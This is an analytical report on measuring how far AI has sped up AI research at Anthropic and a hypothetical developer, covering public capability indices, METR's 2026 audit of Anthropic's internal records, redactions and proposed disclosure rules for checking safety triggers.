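To explain the bend in its own trend at Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the AI models of the time had not given them significant help. It called this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would reveal its research. Such interviews can probably establish who had an idea, but they are worse at showing whether it would have gone untested for months if AI hadn't been writing code for everyone else.

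Anthropic also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or different in kind, and in some cases the model had carried out an approach specified by a person. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the claims in AI's favor. It had likewise followed up only on the February survey answers that implied more risk. Such checks can lower an estimate of AI's contribution but can hardly raise it.

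Anthropic also argued that earlier models would have caused any speedup before Mythos Preview, so the bend didn't count against the new model. Redwood Research thinks this is backward, since a stronger model should speed research up even more than the weaker ones did. Redwood seems right, and for a usage-based trigger it doesn't matter which of the company's models caused the speedup.

### Withholding AI on purpose

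The most direct way to find out how long tasks take without AI is to forbid it on randomly chosen ones, as METR did in its developer trials. METR calls such trials very expensive. If each of Larkfield's 400 researchers finishes 20 tasks a quarter, withholding AI from a random 5% would affect 400 of 8,000 tasks. With a typical spread in task length, this would be enough to measure the time saved to within about 10%. If AI makes tasks twice as fast, the tasks done without it take twice as long, and the trial adds 5% to the quarter's work. If AI makes them ten times as fast, the trial adds 45%. A company could limit the extra work by stopping each task after a fixed time, but then it would learn only a minimum value for the speedup.

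People working without AI today also differ from people who worked before AI. One Anthropic employee said this year that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Someone that out of practice would be slow without AI, so comparing their speed with and without it would exaggerate how much AI helps. But they would still be using tools that AI had built for their colleagues, which would hide some of the benefit.

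Such a trial measures time saved on tasks, which is the least useful of the three meanings of "twice as fast". To measure the effect on progress, Larkfield would have to take AI away from whole teams for months, and the company would fall behind its competitors. With perhaps ten teams, differences in talent and luck would make any effect hard to detect unless it was huge.

An easier option is to give each new model to teams in random order. Security approvals often delay access for some teams anyway, so randomizing the order adds little burden. But this compares each model only with the one before it, and errors compound when the company combines several comparisons to estimate the total speedup. Four models that each add 30% make researchers 2.9 times as fast. If the gain from each model could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the total could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.8 times.

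### Does the developer know its own speedup?

By July 2026, people had drawn very different conclusions about Anthropic from much the same records. With Redwood Research's constants, the staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift implies overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 implies about 1.4, and Rush's allowances for wordy and useless code imply about 1.2. All three are below two, so even without knowing what the speedup was, Anthropic could reasonably judge that it had not doubled its rate of progress. But the staff's estimate gives 2.1 if research labor matters somewhat more than Redwood Research assumes, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.55. Webull reports that by August, Anthropic had become less confident that the speedup was below twofold.

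Anthropic knows its headcount, its chips and its models' scores, but it can only estimate its realized speedup. It could improve the estimate considerably with cleaner code measurements, properly designed surveys and staggered access to new models. But it can't record how fast research would have gone without AI, and when the speedup is near a twofold trigger, that uncertainty is enough to change the conclusion about whether the trigger has been met.

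## Can outsiders measure realized speedup from public data alone?

Even when a developer keeps its records private, realized speedup is partly visible from outside, because anyone can test the models it sells. If AI is speeding up a company's research, its models should improve faster, and public test scores should show it. But as of September 2026, the best public scores were still rising along the same straight line as in 2024. Two months later, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

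### How a capabilities index works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. A capabilities index joins many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its index borrows a formula from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

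C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but s is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

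Epoch AI estimates every C, D and s together from a table of benchmark scores. The table covers 59 benchmarks and yields ratings for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Two models can be compared even if they haven't been run on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it has no built-in assumption that progress is steady. An outsider can plot each record rating against the model's release date and look for a change in slope.

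However, going from 150 to 160 may not be as big an advance as going from 130 to 140, so a bend in the line could come from the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, offers some reassurance. Its scores closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so each extra point went with roughly the same percentage increase in task length. But both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers and could share the same distortion.

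### What the public trend shows

Epoch AI looked for a bend in model scores up to December 2025, using the 17 models that had set a record. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, fitted two straight lines that met at each date, and kept the date with the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the 90% interval for this ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Even with hindsight, an outsider couldn't tell from these scores whether the pace had doubled, and couldn't date the change to within a year.

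Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures of AI progress. Progress had sped up on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several curves fit about equally well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration.

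Checking a usage-based trigger this way could give a false alarm. Ho and colleagues estimate that the pace after the 2024 bend was 1.95 times the earlier pace. A twofold trigger based only on the slope would have come very close to firing because of a new training method, which people almost certainly developed.

The record has risen steadily since then. Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found a linear trend of 14 points a year from September 2024 onward. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5 when the trend was at 162.0, and no model released by mid-August had beaten that score.

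The same table shows a different pattern for Anthropic alone. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company's best public score rose by 12.9 points a year. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 it rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. But if the second period runs to mid-August, when Fable 5 was still Anthropic's best, the pace is 17.9 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. This calculation is crude because it uses only a few endpoints, and the 90% interval for Fable 5's score alone is more than six points wide. Some of the gain also came from catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 and Fable 5 held the record. An outsider could reasonably have suspected that Anthropic had sped up, but could not have known by how much.

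### A jump or a new pace?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release publicly, shows how hard it is to interpret a single surprising model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzes the trend Anthropic published for its own models. It estimates by eye from the graph that the score rose from about 153 to 161 in the two months after Opus 4.6, a gain that would previously have taken about six months. The eight months in the title come instead from the steepest of Anthropic's fitted slopes, 67.4 points a year, at which two months of progress equal 8.6 months at the old pace.

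The fit exaggerates the change in slope because its two lines have to meet at the breakpoint, so any sudden jump shows up as a steeper slope. This is why Anthropic's ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28. The gain is spread over four and a half months with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, but over only two with it at Opus 4.6. Epoch AI also made the lines meet when it analyzed the 2024 bend. In a later report, it allowed a gap between them and found that reasoning models had brought both a one-time jump and a faster pace.

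Suppose Larkfield's models improve by one point a month, it releases one every two months, and a new model gains six points instead of the usual two. Larkfield may have found a single improvement worth four points, or its pace may have tripled. Both explanations fit the new model's score, but the next model should gain two points if the jump was a one-off and six if the pace has tripled. The 90% intervals on Epoch AI's scores for the best recent models extend about three points in each direction, so that four-point difference may not settle which explanation is right. By the second model after the jump, the predictions are eight points apart, which would probably settle it, but only after a four-month wait.

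In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview: a fluke or Anthropic catching up, an unusually large training run, models learning general skills for long tasks, or the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. He found the first two most plausible. Epoch AI had published no score for the model, but outsiders who converted Anthropic's figure to the public scale got about 161. Epoch AI's trend for that week was just under 160, with a 90% interval from 157 to 164. Mythos Preview could therefore be a large advance for Anthropic, which had been behind, and still be in line with the field's trend.

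Later public models didn't resolve the question. In November, Mowshowitz thought one could still argue from public models alone that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Only the scores of unreleased models ruled this out.

### Other reasons for a steeper line

Larger training runs can steepen the line without any help from AI. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Ho and colleagues estimated how much computing power adds to capability by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. By their average figure, five times the training compute adds 0.27 units on their scale, where the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year. The larger run alone would then add about six months of normal progress, which equals the whole jump as read from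 Anthropic's graph.

That estimate is rough because it comes from much older models and uses size as a stand-in for compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 operations to train, which would be roughly in line with the industry's long-term growth. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the actual figure. If the run was unusually large, the pace should drop back once the company can't keep increasing its compute so quickly.

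Companies also choose what to release and when. Epoch AI's public table has no entry for Mythos Preview, so the trend leaves out whatever that model contributed. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If Larkfield publishes a model every six months, its public record may be almost six months out of date. If it switches to monthly releases, the record becomes more current, and the trend line steepens for a while even though research is no faster. Epoch AI corrected for this by drawing a line between successive record scores instead of keeping each score flat until the next, and its main conclusions did not change.

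Benchmark tuning is another problem. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, while Google's models tended to do the opposite. A company that moves staff from images to code will rise faster on an index full of coding tests. It might do so simply because customers pay for coding, without cheating or caring about the index. A company that wanted to look slow could neglect the benchmarks that outsiders watch.

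### Money, hiring and what staff say

Outsiders can track spending on computing power fairly easily. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A company whose researchers had sped up would want more chips for their experiments, but a company with more customers would also want more chips to serve them. Extra chips also speed up research by themselves, so a purchase that is evidence of faster research is also evidence that AI isn't the cause.

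Prices and revenue are no clearer. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. The rise would make sense if AI workers were becoming more valuable, though Todd also wonders whether it was a blip caused by Anthropic's coding products. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up without either main company growing faster. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

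Hiring is probably the weakest signal. If AI did the work of junior researchers, Larkfield might advertise fewer junior jobs, or it might advertise more because each person could supervise ten agents.

Statements by the company and its staff are more useful, because outsiders can work out what they imply. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift, for instance, started from Anthropic's published figure for merged code. If Anthropic had also claimed that AI barely helped its researchers, it would have had to explain the eightfold increase in merged code. But this check works only because Anthropic chose to publish the figure.

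Informed outsiders can also guess. *My picture of the present in AI* expects that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. Such guesses may rank companies well, but they have been less reliable about the size of the speedup. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

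### How far to trust an alarm

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether an index could serve as an alarm. They generated scores for imaginary models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise. Detection took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up, which is closer to what happens if one developer pulls ahead. When they simulated steady progress, the method gave a false alarm in 38% of cases on average.

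Suppose progress doubles in one period out of five, and the alarm never misses a doubling. In 100 periods there would be 20 real alarms and about 30 false ones, so only 40% of alarms would be correct. That is still twice the 20% chance before the alarm, and enough to justify asking the developer for its records. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

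Even a correct alarm would come late. Suppose AI doubles Larkfield's pace of research in January. The first model to benefit finishes training in April and goes on sale in June, and outsiders need until August or September to distinguish the new slope from noise. By then Larkfield has made progress that would have taken about 16 months at its old pace. Outsiders wait longer if Larkfield keeps its best models for internal use. Redwood Research raises the same problem for judging Anthropic's predictions about powerful AI, since public evidence could lag if Anthropic doesn't release its strongest systems quickly.

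Public scores are better at exposing an implausible denial. If Larkfield's best score rose by 12 points last year and 30 this year, the company couldn't credibly claim that its models were improving at the same pace. It could still say that AI contributed little to the faster improvement, and no benchmark would disprove that. A steady public trend wouldn't rule out a speedup, because the company might not be selling the models that broke the trend.

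In August 2026, Anthropic's public scores were rising at 1.4 to 1.7 times the earlier pace. That rate is consistent with both its public statement that research had not yet doubled in speed and its private statement that research plausibly had.

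## What did METR find when Anthropic opened its internal data?

Public test scores couldn't show whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of progress, but the company's own records might. Anthropic let a team from METR study those records from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR published its assessment on November 5, concluding that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. The study is the best test so far of whether an outsider can check a usage-based trigger, because METR saw most of what such a check would need.

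### What METR could see

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so eleven weeks came to roughly half a year of work for one person. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and went through records of headcount and AI use. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says Anthropic also offered measures of reinforcement learning and of pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), figures for training compute in each area, and benchmark scores for internal models. Anthropic also offered its own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model.

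Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. This lack of access would be a serious gap in checking a capability-based trigger. It matters less for checking realized speedup, which depends on how fast scores have risen over a year or more, because a week with the newest model wouldn't show that. But with a week's access, METR could have confirmed a few of the latest scores instead of having to take them from Anthropic.

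One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. An outsider's trend line omits any model that a developer gives to its staff but never releases, even though its researchers are using it. With the staff dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions from evidence that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data, although METR got more than it had expected. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

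METR checked Anthropic's conclusions against Anthropic's own data, so Anthropic might have been able to mislead the team. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of roughly this depth can expose cherry-picked results but not sophisticated fraud. There is no sign of fraud here, and it would have been hard to keep fifteen people's accounts consistent with several kinds of falsified records.

### Was progress really twice as fast?

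METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

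Such an assumption can change the conclusion. Suppose Larkfield's old model fails the ten hardest benchmarks and its new one passes five. The new model is clearly better, but the scores alone don't show by how many index points. The gain might be 20 points if the hard benchmarks vary widely in difficulty, or 10 if they are all just above the old model's level. If the normal gain is 10 points a year, the same results could mean that the pace of progress has doubled or that it hasn't changed. The problem gets worse as models reach the top of more benchmarks, which METR notes is happening with Anthropic's models.

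The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the later rise only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading and Anthropic's own trend the better guide. A checker would put Anthropic well below a twofold trigger if they favored the first explanation, but close to it if they favored the second.

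According to Mowshowitz, the internal scores from recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9. This change is small compared with the range of 1.1 to 2.9. The scores were more useful for showing that the faster pace had lasted, because they made a one-time jump at Mythos Preview a less plausible explanation.

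METR's overall judgment drew on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR established fairly convincingly that progress had sped up, but even people who had seen the data had to rely on judgment to say whether the rate had doubled.

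### How much of it was AI?

A usage-based trigger also requires that AI caused the speedup. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before and so could not explain the acceleration.

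The 80% can be combined with the index estimate. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic has added 0.9 of the old pace. AI's share is 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. (Dividing the increase on a logarithmic scale gives 1.9^0.8, which is also about 1.7.)

The remaining 0.18 came from other causes, such as hiring. Without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18) as it would otherwise be. By either comparison, AI's contribution alone would not quite have reached a trigger set at a factor of two. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup at METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3, it alone would have raised the pace to between about 1.2 and 2.6 times the old one.

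The interviews show why METR could only guess how much of the speedup came from AI. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because they needed a day or two of coding, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The staff could see everything METR saw and more, so better access for METR wouldn't have removed the disagreement.

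Staff also reported much larger gains for themselves. In informal Slack polls, they voted by emoji on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work, and the October average was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who rarely use AI may not vote, and voters can see their colleagues' choices.

Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, overall progress would speed up by much less. The simple model from earlier treats labor and compute as equally important and attributes two-thirds of progress to algorithms. In that model, a twelvefold labor uplift would make overall progress about 2.6 times as fast, while a speedup of 1.7 requires only about a fourfold uplift. The 2.6 figure is within the range METR allowed for, but the polls probably overstated the uplift by a good deal.

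Tadepalli disputed METR's 80% figure in late November. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli expects that Anthropic also expanded its compute for experiments as its researchers sped up. Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If compute rises in step with labor, labor contributes 55% of the combined gain. AI labor's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half. AI labor alone would then have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.4 times its previous level.

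METR's 80% is fairer if Anthropic added those chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test. If Anthropic would have added them anyway, Tadepalli's figure is fairer. The difference may not matter for Anthropic's trigger, since 44% of an acceleration could still count as "substantially attributable" to automation, but it could determine whether a trigger with a numerical cutoff for AI's share is met.

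METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". So the substitution clause in Anthropic's threshold, which requires models that could replace its whole research staff, had almost certainly not been met, and any contribution AI made came mostly from helping people.

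### What Anthropic had said in August

METR's team started work on August 12, shortly before Anthropic published its August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered the report on August 14. In it, Anthropic publicly put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2", but privately it thought a higher figure was plausible.

METR reviewed both versions. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

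METR's point was reasonable, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any measurement of this kind. Still, Anthropic had some reason to lean toward a value below 2, because it believed its estimate was too high.

Anthropic and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. On the threshold, METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". That is less definite than a yes or no, but much more than METR could conclude about the February report. METR's review of that report had mainly criticized the argument and the staff survey. In November, METR could calculate its own figure and compare it with the company's public wording.

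METR couldn't establish the exact speedup, but it found that a public statement had left out how close the decision was. This was probably the exercise's most valuable result for external verifiability, because METR needed only the private report and the right to describe it, not a perfect measurement.

Between August and November, the risk report put the speedup at less than 2, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more (as Mowshowitz notes), and METR put it at about 2. A constant speedup of 1.9 would fit all three. The main change may have been in how people described the same pace, though someone following the announcements might have thought that Anthropic was accelerating sharply from month to month.

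### What the public didn't get

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and even describing some of the gaps was difficult without giving away what was in them. Sorted by what someone checking the trigger would want to know, the position was roughly this:

| What a checker needs to know | What METR had | What METR published |
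|---|---|---|
| How fast models are improving | Scores for released and unreleased models | The estimate of 1.9 and how it varies |
| How much of the change is due to AI | Compute, staffing and usage data, interviews, estimates of algorithmic progress | The guess of 80%, without the estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Whether anything will slow progress down | Details of bottlenecks | The conclusion that no obvious bottleneck stands in the way |
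| How fast future models will improve | Forecasts for a future model | No forecasts |
| How compute is split between capabilities and safety | An unfinished check | No conclusion |

The public can therefore follow the argument about pace reasonably well. The argument about causes is much harder to follow, because it takes estimates of algorithmic progress to separate the effect of better methods from that of more chips. Outsiders also have almost no information for judging Anthropic's expectations, even though those expectations alone can meet its threshold. METR gave no separate figures for individual stages of training, where the effect of AI might be easier to see.

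METR reports that Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. But he defended the redactions because he considered the details commercially sensitive and thought rivals could use them to work faster.

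This goes beyond ordinary commercial secrecy, because the threshold exists to guard against the dangers of accelerating research, and checking it by publishing instructions for accelerating research would defeat its purpose. The argument is strongest for the details of bottlenecks, which a competitor could use to decide where to spend its money. It's weaker for a summary figure such as the yearly gain from better algorithms, from which a competitor could learn that faster progress is possible but not how to achieve it. METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

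Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if they were necessary to get the report at all, and he read METR as implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous, so it might not settle the matter. Mowshowitz also backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let people Anthropic hadn't chosen see the full report.

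METR's report supplies part of the published evidence that Cotra called for in September. Other scientists can redo the index estimate with different assumptions, and they can dispute the 80% figure, as Tadepalli did. But Tadepalli had to reason from a general formula, while METR had internal figures. If METR's guess about AI's share was wrong, outsiders are unlikely to find the mistake.

### Who decided what METR could check

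METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the project midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The main findings don't depend on this check, because it wouldn't have shown whether progress had doubled. But it would have helped show whether safety work was keeping up with faster research, which is a large part of why the speedup matters. Anthropic's decision also shows the limits of an invited check, since the company could end a line of inquiry before anyone knew the result.

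*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free tokens. In this study, METR used the tokens mostly for data analysis. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also said that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

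A few weeks into the study, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules.

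The study supports Gyges's point about authority, because METR had no way to insist on the compute check. METR also had only two and a half people to study a company of Anthropic's size. The effect of the social ties is harder to judge, because it isn't obvious which answer a friendly evaluator would have given. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a finding of rapid progress might please investors, but it would also bring the company closer to its own safety threshold. METR did publish conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike, including the one about the August report.

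Two weeks before the study ended, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. (Bank examiners have the law behind them, which METR doesn't.)

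The new publication terms are a bigger change than the laptops. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and it could redact anything non-public from the acceleration study. Under the October terms, it has no veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents.

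If Anthropic had applied those terms to the November assessment, it might have found it harder to remove an estimate of algorithmic progress, which isn't obviously information about architecture. This would depend largely on how broadly the company read the categories. More access also doesn't make a result repeatable. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Six people inside the company can examine more records and ask better questions, but a second team would need to see the same evidence to confirm their answer.

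### Had the trigger fired?

In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR's assessment came out within days. Its central estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, and AI was plausibly the main cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

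The case is less clear under the full clause, which requires the current pace to be double each of two baselines. One is the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. METR instead compared the current pace with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that period. If the company's fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, the ratio of 1.9 drops to about 1.6.

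The other baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. By the earlier arithmetic, progress was about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. With AI responsible for 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to be double this baseline. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 3, so this is possible, but it's well above the central estimate.

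Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how these relate to broader abilities. If models are improving more slowly at work that requires judgment, a doubling on METR's measure could be less than a doubling overall. METR's word for the models of mid-July, "plausible", still seems to describe the observed evidence in November better than "crossed".

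On November 10, Anthropic amended its filing and declared that it had met the threshold. It based the declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, so Anthropic could act without first settling whether the observed pace had doubled.

An outsider has less reason to doubt a company that announces its own trigger has fired than one that denies it, because the announcement normally brings extra duties. But Anthropic made this announcement nine days before its shares began trading, when a claim of accelerating progress could also attract buyers. The forecasts for future models and the details of what might slow them down would best test the claim, but METR could not publish either, though it saw both in some form.

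The choice of "expected" over "observed" may also affect what Anthropic has to do next. Its policy requires external review of heavily redacted risk reports only once the company has concluded that a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its declaration on models it had not built yet, so it could argue that none of the models it was already using had crossed it.

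## What would have to be disclosed for each trigger to be checkable?

METR saw most of the records relevant to Anthropic's speedup, but readers of its November assessment can't check how much of that speedup came from AI. This is partly because of redactions and partly because Anthropic's policy doesn't specify an index, a baseline or a number for AI's share. Even if everything had been published, people would still have disagreed about which figures count.

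Much of the data already exists. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, OpenAI has reported its contributors' productivity, the speed of its experiments, how researchers use coding agents, and how often those agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named a value at which any of these figures would lead to limits. A checkable trigger needs both data and a rule that the developer commits to before seeing the results.

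### What the published proposals ask for

Most published proposals aim to do more than check one trigger. Chan and colleagues want companies to track more than a dozen metrics, because each is flawed but they can make up for each other's weaknesses. Outside groups would help design surveys and write time-tracking software. Governments would collect some of the sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. These could include the capital share (the part of research spending that goes to things like chips rather than people) and how companies divide their computing power.

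Industry-wide aggregates are useful for policy, but they can't show whether one company's trigger has fired. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, doubles its pace and two rivals of the same size don't change theirs, the industry average rises by only a third.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* comes closer to what a checker needs. It proposes disclosures about the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models that companies use in-house. The capability disclosures would inform a capability-based trigger, and the usage disclosures would inform a usage-based one. The paper also weighs the risks of each disclosure against the benefits.

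METR has put more weight on timing. In January 2025, it argued that AI models can be dangerous before a company releases them, so tests just before release aren't enough. In March, it urged the US government to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their research. By November, METR (2025) was planning periodic assessments of individual companies. Periodic assessments are harder to manipulate than assessments tied to a release, because the company controls the release date.

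Brundage and colleagues focus more on the depth of the check. On their scale, an audit of a few weeks could cover the testing for a capability-based trigger, but a usage-based trigger needs at least a months-long audit with access to internal records.

Anthropic and Cotra disagree most sharply over who should see the evidence. Anthropic wants evaluators to have deep access to information it can't publish, and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust an evaluator not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. When a model is far from a threshold, the disagreement matters little because any competent evaluator would reach the same answer. Near the threshold, the answer depends on judgment, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't assess that judgment.

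### What a capability-based trigger needs

Nobody has published a standard schedule for these disclosures. The one below is a plausible starting point:

| Item | What the public gets | What the auditor gets | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model is in internal use | The date, a month later | The date and the model's identity (a regulator gets these too) | Within three working days |
| Access to the strongest internal model | Confirmation that the auditor had it | The version that staff use, without safeguards that block answers | After each notice, and at least quarterly |
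| Elicitation details | A summary | Tools, prompts, tuning and the developer's own best scores | With each round of access |
| Computing budget | Spending per attempt | Enough to match what staff use | With each round of access |
| Rule that turns scores into a verdict | All of it | The same | Before the first test; changes take effect six months later |

The notice stops a developer from keeping its best model in-house while evaluators test the one it is about to sell. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) points out that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A developer could still avoid giving notice by calling every stronger version a minor update. Larkfield could close this gap by giving notice whenever a version scores two index points above the last one it reported.

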